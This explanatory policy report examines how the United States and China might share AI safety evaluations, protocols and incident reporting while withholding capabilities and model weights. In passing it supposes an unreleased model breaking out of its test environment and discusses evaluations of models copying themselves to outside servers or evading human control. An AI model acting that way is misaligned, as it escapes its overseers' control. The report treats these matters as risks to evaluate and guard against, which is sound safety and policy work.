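# Sharing AI safety and evaluation work between the United States and China while withholding capabilities and model weights

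## Background: AI research between the United States and China

The United States and China are the two leading countries in artificial intelligence (AI). Their companies compete to build the strongest models, and both governments treat the technology as a strategic asset. Still, their scientists write papers together, and their officials have met on and off since 2024 to discuss AI's dangers. Some researchers and policy analysts want the two countries to go further and exchange work on AI risks, evaluations and safety, while each withholds anything that would raise the other's capabilities, meaning what its models can do, whether useful or harmful. This separation proposal works only if people can tell safety work from capability work.

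### What could pass between two laboratories

Suppose an American laboratory and a Chinese laboratory both worry that their next models will help criminals break into computer networks, and they want to work on the problem together. They must first decide what each may share with the other.

The easiest thing to share is probably a risk taxonomy, an agreed list of the kinds of harm AI may cause, often with levels of severity. The laboratories might agree, for instance, that a model that discovers a new flaw in widely used software is more dangerous than one that explains a flaw already in textbooks.

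American and Chinese laboratories could share evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. An evaluation of a model's ability to break into networks might consist of a hundred deliberately flawed programs, an instruction to find the flaws, and a rule for scoring the answers. A model's score depends heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and training that testers use to get its best performance, so a laboratory could share the test while withholding its elicitation methods. Sharing a model's score, unlike sharing the test, would reveal something about how strong that model is.

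A safety method is a technique that makes AI systems less likely to cause harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Examples include training a model to refuse requests for attack code and running a second program that monitors the model and halts it when it misbehaves. Some of these methods also improve performance, a side effect that Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) call a capability externality in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give answers they prefer.

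Finally, one laboratory could share a model by giving the other its weights, which are the numbers the model learns in training. The weights and the model's architecture together make up the working model. Whoever holds the weights can run the model without asking its developer, study its inner workings and train it further. To prevent this, some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let outsiders only send questions and receive answers. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Almost all Chinese models are open-weight, according to MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary. Some of a model's abilities can still be transferred without sharing its weights through distillation, in which a developer trains another model on its outputs or internal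 values.

### How closely the researchers already work together

American and Chinese laboratories that shared AI safety work would have plenty of precedent. Bucknall and colleagues report that researchers in the United States and China write more papers together than those of any other pair of countries, including papers on AI safety. They also found that in 2017 China overtook the United Kingdom as the most common country of foreign co-authors on AI safety papers with American authors, and it has remained so since.

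Most AI safety papers by American researchers have no foreign co-author, so China leads only within the minority that do. A paper with authors in several foreign countries counts once for each country. The count leaves out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so it gives no information about whether the ties survived the sharper rivalry of recent years. A list of co-authors also doesn't show what each side contributed or learned.

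The best-known case in industry is Microsoft Research Asia, which Bill Gates set up in China in 1998. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded 01.AI, a Chinese company that builds open models. In 2015 a team led by Kaiming He at Microsoft's lab introduced deep residual networks, a design that made it practical to train neural networks with far more layers than before, and developers worldwide adopted it. This was purely capability work, done in China with American money, and it benefited both countries' industries. Much of the older cooperation between the two countries was of this type, and the separation proposal would rule out its equivalent today.

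How much the two countries would have to share depends on how they cooperate. Bucknall and colleagues divide cooperation into coordination and collaboration. In coordination, the parties acknowledge shared views or agree to pursue common goals independently and in parallel. For example, in the Seoul Ministerial Statement, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union reaffirmed a shared intent about how to design and use AI but undertook no joint work. In collaboration, the parties pursue a shared goal together, as the American and British AI safety institutes did when they ran a joint testing exercise. American and Chinese laboratories could coordinate by adopting the same list of risks and each testing its own models at home, which would require them to share little besides the list. If they tested a model together, at least one of them would have to show the other a test, a score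 or the model itself.

Existing rules give the laboratories limited help with the choice. Universities typically ask researchers to check foreign partners against sanctions lists, consider possible military links, and consult the US list of export-controlled items. Bucknall and colleagues object that few of these tools address the specifics of a given technology. A researcher who uses them may learn that a partner is acceptable without learning whether a particular evaluation is acceptable to share.

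### The official talks

The American and Chinese governments have had much less contact over AI than the two countries' scientists have. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed AI when they met in November 2023, the first time it had been a topic at a US–China summit. Six months later, officials from both countries met in Geneva for the first official bilateral dialogue on AI. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a report from the American Sandia National Laboratories, describes the outcomes as modest. MacCarthy and Schonander attribute much of the trouble to the makeup of the delegations. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials, and the conversation drifted from AI risks to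 politics and trade.

One result followed in November 2024, when Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues describe the understanding as also keeping AI out of nuclear command and control systems, but the wording that MacCarthy and Schonander quote covers only the decision to use the weapons. The understanding was coordination in the sense used above. Diplomats negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, but it was not a treaty, and neither country made its restraint conditional on the other's.

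Formal discussion of AI risks then lapsed until 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander date the revival to 7 April of that year, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model to the public. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to help selected organisations harden their systems against the kind of attacks Mythos made possible. The project grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the model.

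During Donald Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. According to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*, he also said that there would probably be no such discussions if China were ahead, and that the United States would put its own best practices and values into the protocol and then "roll those out to the world". On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the presidents had agreed on a dialogue on AI between the two governments but gave no agenda (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

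Chinese scholars were more specific, and the newsletter AI Safety in China collected their views in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought a sweeping framework was unrealistic and suggested narrower topics, including technical exchanges on safety evaluation, a dialogue on terminology and risk frameworks, and a way to communicate about incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted the two countries to exchange incident reports and methods for model evaluation and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Cai insisted on reciprocity, saying China would not accept a passive place in assessment or compliance frameworks that the United States had defined alone. This condition is hard to reconcile with Bessent's description of the protocol.

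American analysts disagreed about what sort of talks these should be. Chris McGuire, a former official in the Biden administration, wanted agreements that would place some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, hoped for a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on matters such as cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander thought both aims too ambitious for governments that trust each other so little. They recommended that technical experts meet regularly, without trading concessions, to discuss testing protocols, red-teaming and ways of reducing risk. The talks would exclude export controls, Chinese access to American models and pressure on China to restrict its open models. This is close to a diplomatic version of the proposal to share safety work while withholding capabilities, except that MacCarthy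 and Schonander would not use the safety talks themselves to hold back Chinese capabilities.

Bessent had expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks of the May summit. They began in September, and hopes for them were low. Triolo predicted that the first meeting would at most settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

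By then the two countries were arguing publicly over distillation. On 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, formally accused six Chinese firms, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that China rejected the charge as groundless. Bessent, who manages the AI relationship with China, told a congressional committee that "distil" was "a polite scientific word for steal", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

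On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York, and told reporters that the dialogue now existed and might meet again in two months. The United States had also proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, though Bessent did not explain how it would work. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that such a system could begin without strategic trust, as long as both sides acknowledged shared vulnerabilities. He said it would need contact points, emergency procedures and a common way of classifying incidents, which would already be a small risk taxonomy. Earlier direct lines between the two governments give some reason to doubt that the system would work. In 1999, after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, officials in Washington could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

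China and the United States put the dialogue and the channel into writing as part of Xi's state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. The White House wording, quoted alongside a Chinese government text in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly the same but uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The White House also announced that both countries had agreed to use that term for applicable technologies, according to Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods*. The Chinese ministry's list uses only "AI", so the two governments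 had not visibly settled on a shared name for the technology. The design of the channel also seems to have remained open, since on 3 October Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026) still described the channel as something Washington was about to propose.

The clearest official reference to evaluations came on 10 November, in a speech by Bessent to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises the text that the Treasury released. Bessent named three subjects for the dialogue: best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, ways of keeping human judgment in command, and a direct channel for serious incidents. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026),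 the two sides had agreed on the channel, but the United States only "expect[ed]" to exchange testing practices. Testing is not on the Chinese list from September. Sharing best practices is also a modest exchange, since a laboratory can describe how it tests its models without handing over the test questions, scores or models.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour, alongside the leaders' summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). Xi called for closer communication and coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human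 control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has said publicly how it would work or who would monitor it.

Washington tightened its restrictions in the same week. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued new rules against Chinese use of advanced chips through overseas data centres, and two Chinese ministries objected. Bessent saw no conflict between these measures and the talks. In the interview where he announced the military understanding, he also said that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

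As of the start of December 2026, the two governments have agreed in writing to discuss the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for incidents. The evidence for an understanding on military AI is Bessent's statement, supported by a more general remark from Xi. The United States expects the two countries to exchange testing practices, but neither government has announced that they have shared a risk list, a test or a safety method.

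## The case for sharing safety work and withholding capabilities

Supporters of the separation proposal point out that AI can do harm across borders. If a Chinese model helped a terrorist group make a dangerous virus, the epidemic could reach the United States, and an American model that escaped its developer's control could damage Chinese computer networks as easily as American ones. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security*, a 2025 commentary from the American research organisation RAND, adds military crises that begin when an autonomous system fails, and large accidents in AI systems that parts of the world economy depend on. Each country therefore has a selfish reason to want the other's models to be safe.

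Each country also has a selfish reason to keep the other's models from getting stronger, since the same models can write code for cyberattacks, serve armed forces and win customers. The proposal is meant to serve both interests. When an American laboratory gives a Chinese one a better way to control a model, it lowers a risk to Americans. If the method adds nothing to what the model can do, the United States also keeps its lead. A Chinese laboratory can reason the same way about its own methods.

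Sharing safety work while withholding capabilities requires less trust than an arms-control treaty. A country that scraps missiles under a treaty is worse off if its rival secretly keeps its own. But the United States benefits from a safer Chinese model even if China shares nothing in return, and either country can withhold its capabilities without the other's consent. Bucknall and colleagues note that a country with a technological lead may share on its own initiative for this reason, as the United States did with nuclear safety devices in the early 1960s. They are open to such sharing for a technique that reliably makes an AI system less likely to copy and improve itself without human approval, provided that it reveals no sensitive commercial or security information.

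Supporters expect the two countries to gain information as well as methods. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues that leaders who know nothing about the other side's testing will assume it has given up on safety to win the race. Talks cannot show that a government will keep a promise, but Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks they often show whether the other side has seriously studied a risk. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials value the talks for insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities.

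Such insight can benefit one side at the other's expense. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) lists the unintended disclosure of a country's AI capabilities among the harms a dialogue can cause. If a rival learns that the AI systems in a country's critical infrastructure fail easily, for instance, it also learns where to attack.

RAND also argues for starting early, so that experts who may have to cooperate in a future emergency already know each other, even if their first meetings only restate points of agreement. Such contacts can survive bad relations between governments. One example is Brookings's Track 2 dialogue with Chinese experts on AI and national security, in which participants do not represent their governments. Brookings (2026) attributes the dialogue's survival to mutual interest, not mutual trust.

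The case depends on the shared work adding little to a model's capabilities. Supporters disagree about how much safety work meets that condition, so they differ on what to share.

### Sharing procedures but few methods

RAND doubts that technical safety work meets the condition often enough. Training on human ratings can teach a model Communist Party ideology as readily as American values. A developer can use a test of hacking ability to help train a model to hack. Research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which would help Chinese developers who are short of advanced chips.

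Even a method that only made models more reliable could backfire, because people trust reliable systems with more dangerous tasks. RAND compares such methods to seatbelts and brakes that encourage people to drive faster. The Chinese armed forces might adopt a model that was somewhat safer than its predecessors but still unreliable enough to start a crisis.

Chinese researchers may well discover most of these methods themselves, in which case secrecy would only delay them. RAND partly accepts this objection but replies that even a technical lead of months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up.

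RAND therefore considers it safer to discuss how institutions manage risk than to cooperate on technical work. The two countries could compare the risk-management frameworks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance have written. They could also discuss red lines, which mark the point at which a model's abilities or behaviour call for greater concern, and if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to apply certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability.

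The United States may have more to learn from China about incident reporting than to teach it. When RAND wrote, all three of China's AI regulations in force required some form of incident reporting, while American policymakers were still discussing how such a system might work.

RAND's line is easy to apply because a delegate can usually tell a reporting form from a training method. But drawing the line there loses much of the benefit that justified sharing, because a Chinese engineer who receives even an excellent risk-management framework still has to find the technical means of making the model safe.

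Guest and Williams, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, rely more on the difference between public and non-public information. They want Track 2 participants to avoid proliferation, the spread of knowledge about how to build systems with offensive or dual-use abilities (those with both civilian and military, or both helpful and harmful, uses). They also want participants to avoid unintentionally disclosing how strong a country's systems already are. They argue that many subjects carry little risk of either, as long as nobody shares non-public details.

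This leaves many topics to discuss. Participants could compare how developers assess risk before releasing a model and how governments regulate AI. They could discuss which risks need international agreements and how to keep dangerous systems from spreading to third countries. They could also review published research on how AI accidents might happen.

Unlike RAND, Guest and Williams would add some technical safety methods, choosing those with small capability externalities. They suggest three:

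- **Multi-agent safety** keeps AI systems safe when they interact with one another. In the "flash crash" of 2010, interactions between fairly simple algorithms caused real harm in financial markets. A country may be unable to prevent such failures alone, because different owners control the systems involved.
- **Power aversion** discourages a system from acquiring money or influence that nobody told it to seek. It may make the system less capable at tasks that require a lot of influence.
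- **Anomaly detection** identifies when a system is behaving abnormally, for example because it has received an input very unlike its training data. It works as a safeguard and can even slow a system down through false alarms.

They would also share technical details of some evaluations, favouring tests of evasive capabilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself to a server outside its developer's control, over tests of offensive ones, such as knowledge of how to build biological weapons. A rival would have trouble turning a model that evades all human control into a weapon against another country.

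Guest and Williams concede that many safety insights would help a rival's capabilities at least somewhat. Even the choice of subject can reveal information. If American participants kept returning to AI-designed bioweapons, their Chinese counterparts might conclude, rightly or wrongly, that American models had recently improved in that area. Keeping to public information also has a drawback, because participants could often discuss a danger more productively if they described what they had seen in unreleased models.

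### Four areas and four risks

Bucknall and colleagues compare areas of cooperation more systematically, by asking how far each exposes a country to four risks. Cooperation might improve the world's most capable models. It might help a rival more than it helps the country that shares, and so narrow that country's lead. It might reveal sensitive information about matters other than AI. For example, researchers who estimate how a model could attack a country's digital infrastructure may need to know that infrastructure in detail. Finally, it might give a partner a chance to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that the two sides build together.

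They apply these questions to four areas. Verification mechanisms are technical ways of checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power its developer used to train it. Protocols are written procedures and best practices. Infrastructure is the shared software and computers that safety researchers use. Evaluations are the structured tests described in the previous section. The table gives the ratings.

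| Area | Makes the strongest models stronger | Helps the rival more | Exposes other sensitive information | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

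Verification is well suited to sharing because it mostly confirms what a developer has already claimed. Its risks come from the checking process. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre also sees how the owner protects the building, and a partner who helps design a checking device could build in a flaw and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws in them.

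Infrastructure is rated riskier because it has many uses. A partner could run safety experiments on a shared computing cluster one day and develop a harmful system on it the next. But sharing the cluster makes such misuse easier to notice, which is one reason no rating in that row is above moderate.

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are easier places to cooperate than infrastructure and evaluations, though they do not advise against trying the harder ones. Their ratings are reasoned judgements, not measurements, and they often assume that the partners will avoid the most dangerous parts of an area. They leave the benefits of each area for later research. Protocols may look safest partly because they transfer the least, which is also the weakness of RAND's line.

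A shared standard for reporting AI incidents, which Bucknall and colleagues class as a protocol, shows how the four questions apply. The standard would define an incident and specify how serious one must be to require a report, what the report should contain and who should receive it.

Writing such a standard is unlikely to make the strongest models stronger, because the negotiators would be codifying existing knowledge. It is also unlikely to help one country catch up with the other if the negotiators use only knowledge that both countries already have. The minimal rating seems right on these two questions.

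Sensitive information is harder to protect, because even if the standard contains none, the reports that follow might. Existing databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, and Bucknall and colleagues think that data on non-public incidents may also be crucial. If an unreleased American model broke out of its test environment, a useful report would describe what the model did and how, and Chinese readers would learn something about the model's strength and the laboratory's defences. Guest and Williams warn of the same difficulty with safety problems in non-public systems.

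Negotiating the text of a standard gives neither side access to the other's systems, so neither could use the process to plant a backdoor. A government could still push for definitions that suit it. Bucknall and colleagues cite international telecommunications standards that Chinese organisations promoted to their own advantage and China then imposed on foreign companies operating there. They consider such misuse the exception in standard-setting.

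The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 already raises these problems. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asked whether an "incident" would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. A definition that included stolen models could bring the quarrel over distillation into a channel meant for emergencies. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Most of the risk would come with the first serious report rather than with agreeing on a standard.

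### Technical exchange without bargaining

Sheehan accepts more technical exchange than RAND does. In Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel" approach, each country works on safety because its own security requires it, regardless of what the other does. The two countries would share information about emerging threats and best practices for detecting and reducing dangerous capabilities. The government dialogue could handle the more sensitive subjects, and Track 2 dialogues could handle the rest.

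Sheehan weighs a method's effect on safety against its effect on capabilities, and would share one that made models much safer and only slightly more capable. If direct technical exchange proved too risky, the experts could instead discuss their general approaches to testing. Sheehan also expects useful work to come from China. American researchers have studied the safety of the most advanced models for longer, but Chinese researchers may make breakthroughs, and Chinese regulators have years of experience with registering and testing models.

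Sheehan is more willing than Guest and Williams to share tests for whether a model can discover novel pathogens. Sheehan thinks one of the most valuable exchanges would cover approaches to testing whether a model can do this or deliberately evade human control. Guest and Williams would share tests for evading control but are wary of sharing tests for pathogens, because testers often have to draw out the dangerous ability before they can measure it. Sheehan also thinks testing for a capability can come close to building it, but believes experts can do the first without the second.

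MacCarthy and Schonander adopt Sheehan's idea of parallel action and propose that each side share the "approaches and tools" it has developed for a short list of risks. They would start with cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and errors that could cause catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure. Besides testing, the experts would discuss how to make models do what their users intend and how to confine them to safe environments. This would be a lot to share, and MacCarthy and Schonander do not explain how to tell whether a particular tool would also make a rival's model stronger.

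They are stricter about the three subjects they would exclude. One is restrictions on open models, because China would see pressure to restrict its models as a disguised attempt to hold back its industry, and the United States encourages open models at home. The experts could still discuss how to make open models more secure, since users' changes to a model may remove the original developer's safeguards.

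They also exclude Chinese access to American models, though they grant that access might help Chinese institutions defend their networks. This exclusion may be hard to maintain. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 Asia Society briefing on the dialogue, reports that Chinese researchers have argued they cannot meaningfully assess a system's safety without access to it. Officials in Washington can easily interpret that argument as a request for sensitive technology.

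Export controls, which limit China's supply of advanced American chips, are the last major exclusion. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says that the Chinese delegation at the 2024 Geneva talks wanted these controls lifted, and it advises Washington to reject any deal that trades chips for safety commitments. Sheehan also advises against such a trade, because making AI safe takes sustained effort and a government that took it up only as a concession would do it half-heartedly. If Chinese officials want only to bargain, Sheehan thinks the United States should walk away.

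Chris McGuire agrees that export controls do not belong in the safety talks but wants to tighten them at the same time. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he predicts that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and recommends a narrow dialogue together with "maximum pressure on export controls" to change Beijing's calculations. According to the news site Domino Theory, McGuire believes China sees the American wish for talks as a chance to win concessions and close the gap in AI.

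McGuire's agenda thus resembles MacCarthy and Schonander's, but it has a different purpose. McGuire hopes that pressure outside the talks will make China more willing to accept limits in them, while MacCarthy and Schonander would not use the talks to seek such limits.

Experts disagree about whether China would cooperate under such pressure. Domino Theory found that some think a safety dialogue requires firm or tighter chip controls, while others think it requires looser ones. The Shenzhen summit of November 2026 offers some support for McGuire. It came only days after the new American chip rules, yet both sides pledged greater cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. But pledges are easy to make, and it remains uncertain whether Chinese laboratories would share useful safety work while the United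 States was cutting off their chips.

### Subjects that both countries already recognise

Discussing a subject may be safe but unproductive if the two countries understand it differently. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They read the documents in the original languages, sorted 430 passages by the risk or form of governance discussed, and rated the overlap between the two countries' views as strong, moderate or weak.

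Researchers found strong overlap between the United States and China on the risks of unreliable systems and of systems that tell users too little about how they work. Overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity, bias, systems that fail in unusual conditions and systems whose reasoning nobody can explain. It was weak only on privacy. The two countries agreed less about governance. Overlap there was strong on using AI to improve safety and on consulting many groups, and moderate on evaluations, adversarial testing, outside audits, licensing and the labelling of AI-generated content.

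Moderate overlap between American and Chinese testing for dangerous capabilities can conceal differences in what each side tests. In American documents, the question was whether a model makes it easier to build a chemical or biological weapon than it would be with the internet alone. A Chinese state-linked institute also tested models for hazardous chemicals, but treated them as a type of illegal content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. Experts from the two countries could agree to "test for chemical risks" and then run quite different tests. The gap may have narrowed since then. The Asia Society reports that version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, explicitly covers cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear misuse as well as loss of control, and grades risks by level.

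Siddiqui and colleagues also found weak overlap on risk assessments. This complicates RAND's suggestion that the two countries compare ways of managing risk, which is among its safest. Weak overlap might make such a discussion frustrating, or it might mean that each country has more to learn from the other. The study cannot settle this, and Siddiqui and colleagues caution that common ground does not show where dialogue would be most valuable. The study's American evidence is also dated, because it draws heavily on a 2023 executive order by President Biden that the Trump administration has rescinded.

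They recommend different forums for different subjects. The governments would discuss tests for capabilities that affect national security and ways to keep advanced AI from criminals and terrorists. Standards bodies would cover reliability and adversarial testing, but only for the safety of commercial products. Companies would work together on labelling AI-generated content. Track 2 dialogues would explore newer ideas, such as special oversight for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. This division would let engineers exchange technical detail about ordinary products without waiting for diplomats to agree about weapons.

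Former negotiators doubt much of this agenda because of their experience. In September 2026 Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, published a poll of experts in the newsletter *ChinaTalk*. One group had taken part in official US–China dialogues under Obama, Trump and Biden, and the other was working in Track 2 dialogues on AI safety. They rated twelve subjects from 1 to 5 for value and for the chance that official talks would make meaningful progress.

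Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but the veterans of official talks gave only two subjects a better than even chance: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The Track 2 group, whose members know the technical work better, was more hopeful about nearly every subject. The veterans have seen more official talks collapse. Kimmel recalls that China suspended several dialogues after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022.

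When Kimmel combined the scores for value and feasibility, the leading subjects were renewed talks on nuclear risk, AI-enabled chemical, biological and nuclear threats, biosecurity controls on models, and risks from non-state actors. The hardest practical problem for the separation proposal is that the two governments' clearest common interest is keeping weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists, yet AI tests related to those weapons are among the most sensitive things they could exchange. Officials could start by agreeing on which dangers every developer should test for, or by describing the safeguards their developers use, without sharing test questions.

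### Who would decide what to share

Even if supporters agreed on where to draw the line, somebody would have to apply it. The Asia Society sees an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, where the people who know how to test advanced models usually lack the authority to make decisions, and those with authority cannot judge the tests.

If a Chinese laboratory asked the United States for help testing whether a model could assist someone in building a nuclear weapon, none of the government bodies likely to be involved would clearly be responsible for the decision. The National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories would know the most, because they have assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a Top Secret setting since April 2024. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has the most expertise in government in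 testing advanced models, but it is not a regulator and its agreements with AI companies are voluntary. Scott Bessent would manage the relationship with China, but he has a small staff and his department has traditionally played little part in AI policy. The National Security Agency would probably want a say in anything involving cyber operations.

CAISI would be the natural counterpart for Chinese testers, but its position is weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government implemented a new executive order.

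China divides the work differently but has the same gap. The Cyberspace Administration registers generative AI services and requires security assessments, and the industry ministry oversees technical standards. The foreign ministry represents China abroad but cannot direct either of them, let alone the security services or the armed forces. China's nearest equivalent to CAISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutions, not an agency. It doesn't test models itself, though several members do. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on a US trade blacklist, which would make its participation awkward.

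If nobody is clearly responsible for deciding what can be shared, agencies might block a harmless exchange because each can object and none has the job of approving it. A company or university might also share something sensitive because nobody had told it not to.

RAND argues that the United States doesn't need an official Chinese safety institute for talks, because several Chinese institutions already do similar work and some of their leading staff support international cooperation. American experts would still need to know what they may tell their Chinese counterparts. Guest and Williams's preference for public information would make this easier to decide, because experts who discuss published research and general procedures don't need an agency to judge whether each secret can be shared.

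Kimmel recommends starting with low-cost information sharing and a working group on one or two subjects. Governments would ask companies, scientists and safety organisations for advice, perhaps through a public call for comments, but would make the decisions themselves. MacCarthy and Schonander want each delegation to combine senior officials who can approve proposals with technical experts from the relevant agencies who understand them.

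How much it would help to send better delegations depends on why the Geneva talks failed, and accounts differ. The Carnegie Endowment, like MacCarthy and Schonander, describes mismatched delegations, which suggests that better-matched ones would do better. The Asia Society says that both governments relied on generalists, and that the channel lapsed because no institution with technical knowledge and authority supported it. If so, even a well-chosen delegation could have nobody at home to carry out what it agreed.

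The Asia Society expects several layers of contact to develop over at least one to two years. Expert bodies would discuss evaluations under the supervision of security and diplomatic officials, and the first joint measures would address dangers that both countries already recognise. The Society hopes the dialogue will lead China to concentrate its testing in fewer, stronger institutions.

It suggests that a new White House AI adviser, filling the post David Sacks left in March 2026, could bring together the expertise and authority of US agencies. It names no comparable figure in China. The leadership there, it argues, has deliberately divided authority over AI, and the officials who negotiate may not control the institutions that matter most.

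## The case for sharing less

Some American politicians, officials and analysts think that even an exchange confined to safety would give China too much. Few of them have publicly argued against safety exchange in particular. Senator Josh Hawley and Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), object more generally to research with Chinese institutions, which would include much safety research. RAND and Chris McGuire give other arguments for withholding, though both favour limited talks.

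### Safer models in weapons and surveillance

RAND's worry that people trust reliable systems with more dangerous tasks also applies to surveillance. A model that often flags the wrong person is of little use to a police force, so if a shared method fixed this fault, the police could start using the model sooner.

RAND cites a nuclear precedent. American policymakers were reluctant to share with Pakistan devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear launches, because they feared Pakistan would then keep its weapons at higher readiness.

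In Congress, the argument covers much more than safety devices. Moolenaar wants government departments and universities to refuse joint research with China on dual-use technology that "could one day be used against our country", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Unveils Legislation to Protect Taxpayer Funded Research From China* (2026). Fox News' *DeepSeek fallout* quotes Hawley as saying that the money and data flowing into Chinese AI "will ultimately be used against the United States". A method that makes a military model more dependable fits Moolenaar's description, although neither he nor Hawley was discussing safety methods.

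Supporters of sharing can answer this objection better for some harms than for others. If a shared method halved the chance that each military use of a model goes wrong, accidents would increase only if the army more than doubled its use. China also has its own reasons to want AI kept under control. Representative James Walkinshaw, a Democrat, said that the Communist Party "doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking their systems" any more than Americans do (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*).

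The objection about surveillance is harder to answer because surveillance systems do harm when they work as intended. A method that stops users from tricking a model into ignoring its instructions would protect a censor's model as well as a bank's. Supporters of sharing would have to choose methods that help a censor less, such as the power aversion that Guest and Williams recommend.

### A lead measured in months

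For years, American officials thought the best American models were about six months ahead of the best Chinese ones. In May 2026, some officials and industry figures believed that Mythos and OpenAI's latest model had extended the lead to between nine months and a year, according to La Nación's *China quiso acceder al modelo de IA más avanzado de Anthropic*. Others warned that China had often caught up quickly.

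If AI speeds up AI research, a small leak could do more harm than it does now. Suppose a shared safety method also saved a Chinese laboratory one month of capabilities work. If AI tools doubled the pace of research in both countries, the laboratory would make as much progress in that month as it does in two months today.

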